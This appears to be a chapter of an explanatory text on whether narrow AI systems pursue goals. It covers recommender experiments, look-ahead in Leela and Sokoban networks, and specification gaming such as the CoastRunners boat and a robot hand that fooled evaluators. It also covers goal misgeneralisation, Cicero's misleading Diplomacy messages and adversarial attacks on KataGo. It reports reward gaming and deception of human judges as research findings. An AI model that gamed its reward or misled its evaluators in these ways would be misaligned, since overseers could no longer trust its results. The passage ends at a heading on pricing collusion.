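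For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts from their personalised timelines and about the latest posts from accounts they followed. The engagement-based timeline contained more angry and hostile political posts than the chronological one, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had picked for them. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, there was less anger and hostility, although this ranking might have strengthened echo chambers. The audit is good evidence that the choice of objective affects what people see, but the researchers didn't follow users to find out whether they changed.

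Piccardi and colleagues tested that step in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Their browser extension used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down the user's feed. Over ten days, people who saw less hostility came to feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more came to feel about two points colder.

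The two studies suggest that ranking by engagement makes people somewhat more hostile to their opponents. Yet Gauthier and colleagues tested X's real feed for much longer and found no change in affective polarisation. Perhaps the extension changed people's exposure to hostile posts far more than switching feeds does, or perhaps the extra entertainment in the algorithmic feed offset the effect of those posts. Optimising for engagement probably caused the change in people's opinions, but this has not been established. An experiment that kept X's system the same and changed only the weights on each response would give a clearer answer.

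### Testing whether a recommender aims to change people

None of these studies shows a recommender selecting content in order to change its users. X's published formula does not depend on a user's political views or on what she will click next month. It does count new follows, but it would count them the same way if following more accounts stopped leading to more engagement. Unless X chose the formula's weights based on their long-term results, the political shift looks like a side effect.

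Recommenders that are rewarded for users' later behaviour are more likely to change what users want as a means of increasing that reward. However, the published tests from platforms that use such rewards measure users' activity, not changes in what users want. Pinterest, for example, tested the rewards in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* on 1.5% of its home-feed traffic for three to four weeks, and counted sessions and active users.

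In *RecoMind* (2025), Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues at Pinterest compared a recommender trained to maximise engagement over a whole session with one that always picked the best next item. On a live video platform, the session-trained recommender increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. It might have done this by changing what viewers wanted, or by varying the videos so that viewers got bored less quickly, and engagement figures alone can't show which.

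A fuller experiment would randomly assign consenting users to one of three recommenders that differ only in their reward:

- a *next-click* recommender, trained only on the immediate response;
- a *long-horizon* recommender, trained on total clicks over several weeks;
- a *fixed-interest* recommender, also trained over several weeks, but with later clicks on each topic scaled down to the rate the user had at the start.

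The researchers would measure users' interests before the experiment and at intervals during it, using surveys and occasional pages of randomly chosen videos. Responses to the random pages matter because clicks in the ordinary feed depend on what the recommender shows as well as on users' interests.

In the earlier example of football clips and chess lessons, the long-horizon recommender does best by showing the lessons first. For the fixed-interest recommender, the later chess clicks count only at the original 10%, so the same sequence is worth 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, compared with 4 for football, and it should go back to showing football. If the real long-horizon recommender gave up early clicks to show material that changed people's interests, and the fixed-interest one stopped doing so, this would be strong evidence that the long-horizon recommender showed the material because it changed their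 interests.

If people's interests changed just as much with the next-click recommender, the change would be a side effect of the recommender following their tastes. If the fixed-interest recommender still showed the lessons, they would have to be useful for some reason other than changing people's interests, such as variety.

Each recommender would need regular retraining on its own users' responses. During the experiment, the company would also have to stop choosing between versions by their long-term engagement, because that selection could give the next-click recommender a longer horizon. To avoid harming people, the researchers could look for changes in hobbies and leave politics out. Only a platform, or researchers with access to one, could run this experiment.

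## Whether game-playing systems plan

Outsiders have to infer what a commercial recommender is doing from its effects on people. But some strong game-playing programs are open to anyone, so researchers can examine their internals for evidence of planning.

The two noughts-and-crosses players described earlier play identically until the rules change, so predicting which of them could adapt requires knowing how each one chooses its moves. Knowing this also makes it possible to locate the goal. In the player that searches, the goal is the line of code that scores a finished game. The player that uses a table has no such line, because whoever compiled the table used the scores to choose the moves and recorded only the moves.

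A complete table is possible because noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions. Chess has far too many, so a strong chess program must handle positions it has never encountered. It could do this by searching, or by applying a huge number of rules of thumb.

### Search that programmers wrote

*Minimax* is the standard way to search a game for two players. The program assumes that it will always choose the move that is best for itself, and that its opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for it. Every position then has a value:

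- if the game is over, the value is the final score;
- if it is the program's turn, the value is the highest among the positions it can move to;
- if it is the opponent's turn, the value is the lowest among the positions the opponent can move to.

In an invented game, the program makes one move, the opponent makes one of two replies, and the game ends. The table gives the program's score for each reply.

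| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Value of move | Value if all scores change sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 3 | −9 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 | −6 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1 | −4 |

Move A offers the highest score and the best average, but a competent opponent would limit the program to 3. The program therefore plays B, which guarantees 5. If someone reverses the aim of the game by changing the sign of every score, the same program plays C without retraining, so it passes the adaptation test.

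A chess program can't search to the end of the game except in simple positions. It has to stop some moves ahead and estimate who is winning. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, uses a neural network for these estimates and for deciding which moves to examine. For any position, the network outputs a value (the expected result) and a probability for each legal move, called the *prior*. The program then uses *Monte Carlo tree search*. It repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, and at each step it takes the move with the highest

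Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found so far after move a in position s, P(s, a) is the prior, N(s) is how many times the search has visited the position, N(s, a) is how many times it has tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program updates the averages for all the moves that led there. After many repetitions, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

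Suppose that c is 1.5, and that the search has visited a position 100 times. Two of the possible moves look like this:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet rook move | 0.60 | 79 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Knight sacrifice | 0.05 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The network gave the sacrifice a low probability of being the right move, but the few lines the search has tried have scored well, so the program searches it again. If the opponent has a good reply, the sacrifice's average score will fall once the search finds that reply. Otherwise, the search will visit the sacrifice more and more often, and the program may play it.

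A programmer can check directly whether a tree-search program plans by printing the search tree and seeing which reply led the program to reject a move. AlphaZero adapts less completely than plain minimax to a change of goal. If someone reversed the winning condition in chess, AlphaZero's search would score finished games correctly at once, but its neural network would misjudge unfinished games until someone retrained it.

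### Looking inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine of the same type as AlphaZero. Its network plays well even without the search, with a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. When it plays this way, it chooses each move in a single pass through its layers. The version that researchers have studied most learned to imitate the results of an earlier version's search. It might have done so by learning to look ahead, or just by learning which moves tend to turn out best.

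In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that the network represents future moves. The network has a separate list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares, and its 15 layers update these lists in turn. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

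They tested this by *activation patching*. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a copy with a small change, such as an extra piece. Each change had to greatly affect Leela's choice of move but barely affect the weaker network's, so that it would mostly disturb something more sophisticated than simple rules of thumb. They then ran the original puzzle again, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If this greatly changed the output, the original activations held information that the network needed.

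The landing square of the third move (counting both players' moves) was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Among the squares other than the first and third moves' landing squares and the square with the altered piece, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only 37%.

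The researchers also found that one of the network's *attention heads*, which pass information between squares, often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention values to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a small program that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. Given the landing square of the first move, it identified the landing square of the third with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%, so the first probe was not simply solving the puzzles itself. Probing shows that the information is present, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention such as patching.

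These results are strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions that the network gets right. They don't show that it compares different lines of play, as minimax does, because the study followed only one line in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves roughly equal chances. Disturbing the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This is what one would expect if the later moves in both lines affected the choice.

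Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the probe was not very accurate for the seventh. The mechanism depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The attention head that carries information back from the third move mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and it mattered more if checkmate was coming. But it seemed to respond the same way to similar patterns of moves whether they came sooner or later in the line, which suggests that the network had learned something more general than a separate trick for each move. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern-matching.

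### Finding the right move and not playing it

A program that searches and finds a forced checkmate will play it, but Leela's network sometimes doesn't. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek passed activations from the middle layers directly to the part of the network that picks the move, to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The same selection criteria gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so such failures are not rare.

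Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier patching and probing experiments on these puzzles and found similar signs of future moves, though with somewhat smaller effects, so a lack of look-ahead did not explain the network's mistakes. The right move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. The last layers seemed to favour safe play, which is usually sensible but was wrong in these puzzles. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

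In 97% of these puzzles, the network also estimated a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move it chose, so comparing the two estimates would have led it to the right move. The network can therefore look ahead without reliably choosing the move with the best predicted outcome.

A newer version of Leela has similar blind spots. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position in which White can give checkmate immediately. The network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They broke the network's calculations down into simpler features and found largely separate pathways for the candidate moves. They traced the mating move's lower probability to features that gave too much weight to the defensive role of a white pawn. The full engine could detect the checkmate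 with even one move of explicit search.

### A network that learned to solve Sokoban

The chess network learned from the results of a search. The clearest evidence that planning can arise without such training comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve.

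Researchers have examined the internals of several networks that share a design and learn Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The network typically gets a reward of +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking it off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. Nobody gives it the rules or a search procedure. It keeps internal activations from one step to the next and runs through its three layers three times before each move.

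Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count such a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, from the network's activations for each square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the grid, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

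To test whether the network acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They altered its activations so that the probe would read "never" along the short route and the direction of the long route at its start. When they did this to the player's route in the third layer, the network solved 98.8% of the levels by the long route, compared with 27.8% after random changes of similar size. For routes along which it pushed a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

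The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker and consists mostly of examples. In one, the arrows first follow an obvious but blocked route, then switch to a longer one that works. Bush and colleagues also found that the plans improved when they made the network wait five steps before acting. The network began to benefit from this extra time at about the point in training when the probes could first read its plans well.

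In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied harder levels and could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Giving the network six extra steps of computation before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. Much of the benefit came from not pushing the first box too soon. On levels that the network solved only with the extra computation, it otherwise pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early.

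The network also learned to give itself more time to compute. At the start of a level, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other games. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network wait six steps before its first move, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, and these replaced much of the circling with standing still. Time to compute therefore seems to work as an instrumental goal for this network. Training rewarded the circling because it led to more solved levels, and the network need not represent time as valuable.

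### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, explains how the same network makes its plans. Its internal state includes 96 grids of numbers, called *channels*. For example, a high number at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The researchers classified 59 of the channels as storing paths. When they repeatedly erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

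The network builds a route by repeating a few simple operations:

- It marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes and targets.
- It extends each route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It continues in a straight line more readily than it turns.
- Where a route hits a wall, a negative number appears and spreads back along the route, erasing it and leaving room for an alternative.
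- Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker one.

In one level, the researchers made the negative numbers at a wall positive. Instead of backing up, the network then planned a route straight through the wall. In their 2024 paper, several of the same researchers had tentatively concluded that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. In the newer work, the researchers did find competing routes and a way of choosing between them, but the choice doesn't depend on calculating the total reward.

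In another experiment, the researchers gave the network two partly drawn routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The shorter route was better because every step carried a penalty of 0.1, but the network chose the longer one because its signal reached the gap more strongly. When the researchers left a third square out of the long route, the network chose the short one. In ordinary levels, the network usually picks short routes because they join up first, not because it has compared their lengths.

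The method also fails over long distances. Training used grids of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. To test larger grids, the researchers had to replace the network's output stage, which accepted only that size. The modified network solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however much extra time it had. The signal faded as the route grew, so the two ends never joined. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 strengthened the signal enough to solve zigzags up to 25 by 25, but with larger multipliers the plan could get stuck in a loop. Minimax may take impossibly long on a larger problem, but its rule for combining values works at any depth.

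### Planning or pattern-matching?

On the sceptical reading, these networks have only learned elaborate patterns. Leela's look-ahead depends on the type of puzzle, and a preference for safe moves can override it. The Sokoban network's signals fade on boards much larger than those it trained on, and small changes to an obstacle can alter its route for no good reason. Networks that had learned a general search procedure would not have these weaknesses.

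But a system can do both pattern-matching and planning. The Sokoban network's rule for extending a route by one square is a simple pattern. By applying the rule repeatedly, the network can build a route through a maze it has never seen, abandon the route at a wall and try another. A lookup table can't do this for a position it doesn't contain. The network also meets the three conditions set by Bush and colleagues, though the evidence that it evaluates its plans is less direct than the evidence for the other two conditions. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it is also an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it has an internal planning process and a learned measure of value. This is reasonable if a signal that spreads from the targets and fades at walls counts as representing an objective. However, the signal is a rough substitute for the reward, as the network's choice of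 the longer route shows.

"Look-ahead" describes Leela's network without search better than "planning" does. Later moves influence its choice, and it seems to weigh alternatives, but it doesn't consistently act on what it finds. The full engine does plan, because its programmers added a search that compares outcomes.

The Sokoban network partly passes the adaptation test. Bush and colleagues found that its plans changed when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, so it can adapt how it pursues its goal without retraining. The goal itself is harder to change. If the reward were for keeping boxes off the targets, the frozen network could not detect the change and would presumably go on pushing boxes onto them. It would probably also fail if the "up" command suddenly moved the player down, since its weights encode where each move leads. An equivalent experiment for Leela would reverse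 or alter the rules of chess, and Cruz suggests testing whether look-ahead carries over to slightly different rules.

### What keeps the plans on the board

None of this planning extends beyond the game, because of how the systems are built. Leela's network receives a chess position and outputs probabilities for moves, after a fixed step sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. The Sokoban network can move up, down, left or right. Its path channels represent movement across squares, so they cannot represent a plan such as "stop the researcher from ending the session".

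Training didn't encourage the network to develop one either, because the reward depended only on the boxes and the number of steps, and no move could affect whether the researchers kept the program running. The network could gain time only within the game, by walking in circles before a push, and had no way to obtain a faster computer.

More skill at the game would not by itself remove these limits. A chess engine that looks 40 moves ahead instead of 10 still predicts only chess positions. To plan for anything else, it would need information about the world outside the game, actions that affect that world, and a way to predict their results. A programmer who connected the same search to a company's bank account would supply all three.

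## When game-playing systems pursue the wrong thing

A system can play a game skilfully and still not do what its designers wanted. In *specification gaming*, the designers reward the wrong thing, and the system gets a high score in a way they didn't intend. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right, but the system learns to pursue something else that coincided with reward in training. If it keeps pursuing that thing when doing so no longer earns reward, it scores badly despite playing competently.

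### A boat race without a finish

The best-known case of specification gaming comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players earn points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race, and trained an agent to maximise its score.

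The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could by completing the course normally.

A boat can score more by circling than by finishing the race. Suppose a course has 40 targets worth 10 points each, so that a perfect race earns 400 points and then ends. A boat that circles and hits three targets every six seconds earns 300 points a minute, so it passes 400 after 80 seconds and can keep scoring.

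DeepMind's Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, blame poor *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal. There is a safe way to do this. The designers give every position s a value Φ(s), such as the fraction of the course completed, and for each move from s to s′ they pay

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the discount factor γ is 1, a boat that returns to its starting point loses as much reward as it gained, so it gets no net reward for going in circles. In CoastRunners, however, the boat could get more reward by hitting the targets each time they reappeared.

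The agent's behaviour scored well on its training objective but served its makers' purpose badly. It isn't evidence of an internal aim, because a well-timed habit of steering in a circle would score as highly as a plan to do so. Nobody was at risk, and OpenAI called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game. The collisions were side effects that reduced the agent's reward too little to matter, and the same reward would provide no more incentive to avoid them if it were used to train a real boat.

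Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of specification gaming by 2020. In one, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block over instead. In another, human evaluators judged from a video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

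The robot hand is the more worrying of the two because its reward depended on human error. If the evaluators had also had a side view, hovering would have received no reward and training would have stopped favouring it. Their false belief was therefore a means to the reward, at least for the hand and its training taken together, even if the hand itself had no representation of the evaluators. The only loss was a failed experiment, but a cleaning robot trained on its owner's approval could learn to push dirt under the sofa in the same way.

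A collection of failures can't show how often they happen. But Krakovna and colleagues expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, because a weak learner may never find a loophole that a stronger one would exploit.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent starts on the left and has to avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, which is exactly what the designers wanted to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

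An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so success rates are misleading without a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that just moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. They think the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (The paper also promotes the proprietary remedy of a company, Aligned AI, which raised the figure to 71.70% with further training and one hint from a person.)

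More varied training largely prevents the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became far less likely to miss the coin and run to the end, and more randomness helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins placed only in the last 20% of the level, but anywhere within it, could also find them in the rest of the level.

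Two components of the original agent had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the system as a whole had no single goal, such as reaching the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right. But its critic, the component that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to these estimates.

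"Move right" also describes the agent's behaviour more than an outcome it brings about. A second game from the same study gives a clearer example of a misplaced goal. The agent has to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Keys had been an instrumental goal in training, and the agent went on pursuing them when extra keys no longer helped it open chests, much as Dickinson's rat kept pressing its lever out of habit.

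The goal that best predicts the agent's behaviour in these games differs from both its makers' purpose and the training objective. The only consequence was a low score. Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure could be more dangerous than plain incompetence, because the agent can use all its skill to reach the wrong result. The closest parallel among narrow systems already in use would be a recommender like the invented one that keeps steering people to football channels during the summer break.

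### How rare the exceptions can be

The figure of 2% for CoinRun doesn't hold for every game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. In most training levels, the cheese is in the top-left corner. Suppose it is somewhere else in 1% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner does as well as possible in the other 99%, so learning to look for the cheese would improve its average reward by about 1% at most. Training never finds a perfect policy, and may well stop before making such a small improvement. The paper proves that training can end with a policy that pursues the corner if the share of exceptional levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best possible average reward.

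In the experiments, the mouse kept failing in this way until the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of training levels. The figure was also about 10% in a version with keys and chests, but 1% was enough in a third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the mouse could learn to look for the dish instead.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by *regret*, which is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets. If a mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it isn't. If a second program searches for high-regret levels and makes the agent practise on them, the rare levels with cheese elsewhere become common in training.

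This worked well when the second program had the exact value of the best possible reward. The strongest version prevented the failure in all three games at every nonzero proportion of exceptions tested, down to one level in 100,000. But designers of real systems would usually have to estimate the best reward, and in the game with keys and chests, one version that relied on estimates did worse than ordinary training. The method also depends on the reward still being correct in the unusual cases, so it would not have helped with CoastRunners, where the reward itself was the problem.

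### Inside the maze agent

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes, and researchers have since used one of these agents to study whether a network contains anything like a goal. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead.

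*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. One of these, the straight-line distance to the cheese from the point where the paths divided, still helped predict the choice after the researchers controlled for path length. This suggests that the agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the path to it was long.

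The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network track where the cheese is, with high values near its location. To check whether the network uses this information, they replaced the values in those channels with values from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

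The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This control was only partial. It worked best for places near the agent's usual route to the top right. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

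The maze agent is better evidence of an internal aim than the boat or the coin-collector. It contains the kind of inner representation that Okasha looked for, and changing that representation changes where the agent goes. But to meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, the agent would have to compare possible routes by where they lead, and the experiments don't show that it does. The agent also has at least two aims, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues. Both aims are to reach places in the maze, so neither could harm anyone.

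### Preferences that outlast their training

The coin and cheese experiments each involved a few agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns across 108 agents. They trained each one in small mazes to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again on another object. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, including some of unfamiliar shapes and colours, and recorded which it reached first. They repeated this test 100 times for each of 276 pairs of objects.

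Training had never asked the agents to choose between objects, so their choices might have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the agent would prefer object A to object B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(score B − score A))

If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, for example, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time and over the third 88% of the time. Scores calculated from three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even in situations unlike their training.

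Earlier training also affected these preferences. An agent that had first learned to reach one object often still favoured that object's features after training on another. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent favoured that feature more strongly and learned less about the new object's other feature. A designer who retrains a system for a new purpose therefore can't assume that the old goal is gone.

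Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. When they fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the rounds did almost as well, so the order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

It is unclear how widely the details of Brown and Young's results apply. Their agents usually relied more on shape than on colour, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and when they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and one training method, and trained each agent once. Their results support Dennett's idea of a goal as a way of predicting behaviour, but provide little evidence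 about what the agents represent internally.

### Bluffs and broken promises

Some games reward players for misleading each other. In 2019, the poker program Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em. It bluffed often and well, though nobody had programmed it to bluff. It learned by playing against copies of itself, working out how much better other actions would have done, and choosing the better ones more often.

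A simple example shows why this leads to bluffing. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot, and a player bets another 100. The opponent must risk 100 to win 200. If the player bets only with strong hands, the opponent can always fold, and the strong hands win little. If a fraction x of the bets are bluffs, calling gains the opponent, on average,

200x − 100(1 − x)

This is zero when x is one-third. At that rate, the opponent gains nothing by calling or folding and can't exploit the player. A program can learn such a proportion without representing what an opponent believes.

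Bluffing works only because opponents can't see the cards. If everyone played with their cards face up, self-play would stop producing bluffs, so the opponent's uncertainty is a means to winning chips. Pluribus and its training together are goal-directed in this sense. Its bluffs did not wrong the professionals, who had agreed to a game in which bluffing is normal. Someone who secretly used such a program to play for money online could harm other players, but the decision to cheat would be that person's.

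Meta's Cicero, from 2022, is a harder case because it misled people in ordinary language. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, with no binding promises, and then move at the same time. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the average. One part planned its moves and predicted those of the other players. Another part, a language model trained on messages from human games, wrote messages to fit the plan. Meta said it had designed Cicero to be largely honest and never to betray an ally intentionally.

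In 2024, Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and other critics argued that Cicero had deceived people anyway. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea. It then told England it would support them if anyone entered the North Sea, and told Germany that England trusted it. The critics said this could not be a change of mind because the agreement with Germany came first. Meta replied that Cicero was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the work in its products. The reply addresses the risk to the public but not whether Cicero deceived its opponents.

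The example is good evidence that Cicero's messages misled England, but weaker evidence that the system chose them for that purpose. Human Diplomacy players often make false promises, and a language model that imitates their messages could produce one even if nothing in the system selected it for its effect on England. Researchers could test this by retraining the whole system with opponents that ignore Cicero's messages and checking whether false promises become rarer.

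Pluribus's deception within the rules of poker is very little evidence of how a system would behave outside the game, because the program can only fold, call or raise. Cicero's skill at writing persuasive messages has more obvious uses elsewhere, though Cicero itself plans only moves on a map of Europe. The lesson about training does apply outside games. If misleading someone improves the score, a system may learn to do it without any instruction. Poker's rules permit this, but the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera is a more troubling example than either Pluribus or Cicero because it misled the person judging it, who had not agreed to play against it.

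### Beating superhuman Go programs

The Go program KataGo appears to be a clear case of pursuing a win. It searches ahead, much as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any human. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs that beat KataGo almost every time, even though those programs lose to amateurs.

In Go, players take turns placing stones, claiming territory and capturing enemy stones by surrounding them. The game ends when both players pass. Wang and colleagues' attackers learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and could consult its network to predict its replies. The first attacker left a few stones in areas that KataGo seemed to control. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early. Under the computer rules it had trained on, those areas did not count as its territory because the attacker's stones were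 still there.

The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while doing so could still affect the result. When they trained a new attacker, it found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save them.

| Attack | KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early pass | None | 99.9% |
| Ring, after the change to passing | None | 100% |
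| Ring, after the change to passing | 4,096 positions | 95.7% |
| Ring, original program | 10 million positions | 72% |

When KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts have learned to carry it out themselves. Training the ring attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

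These defeats differ from the failure in CoinRun, where the agent skilfully pursued the wrong goal. KataGo misjudged an unusual type of position, and more search reduced the problem without removing it. Self-play had rarely produced such positions, presumably because a player who aims for them usually loses. KataGo's behaviour is strongly directed towards winning against ordinary opponents, but much less so against these attackers.

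Defending against the attack has proved difficult. Wang and colleagues report that the weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained against it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites other attempts, including replacing part of the usual network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

Wang and colleagues chose to attack KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and they think many other systems are probably vulnerable too. A company that tests a narrow system only under normal conditions could miss a weakness that someone else can find by searching for it. Losing a game of Go is harmless, but an attack on a more important system could cause harm, although any intention to do harm would be the attacker's.

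## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

A pricing program is as narrow as a Go engine. It takes in prices and sales and outputs a price, and the company that runs it may give it no objective except profit. But buyers pay the prices it sets, so it is a good test of whether a narrow learning system can do harm outside games. Rival programs could learn to keep their prices high together, even though nobody programmed them to and they can't communicate.

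Economists call this *tacit collusion*. They don't accept high prices alone as proof of it, and also require evidence that each seller keeps its price high because the others would punish a cut.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

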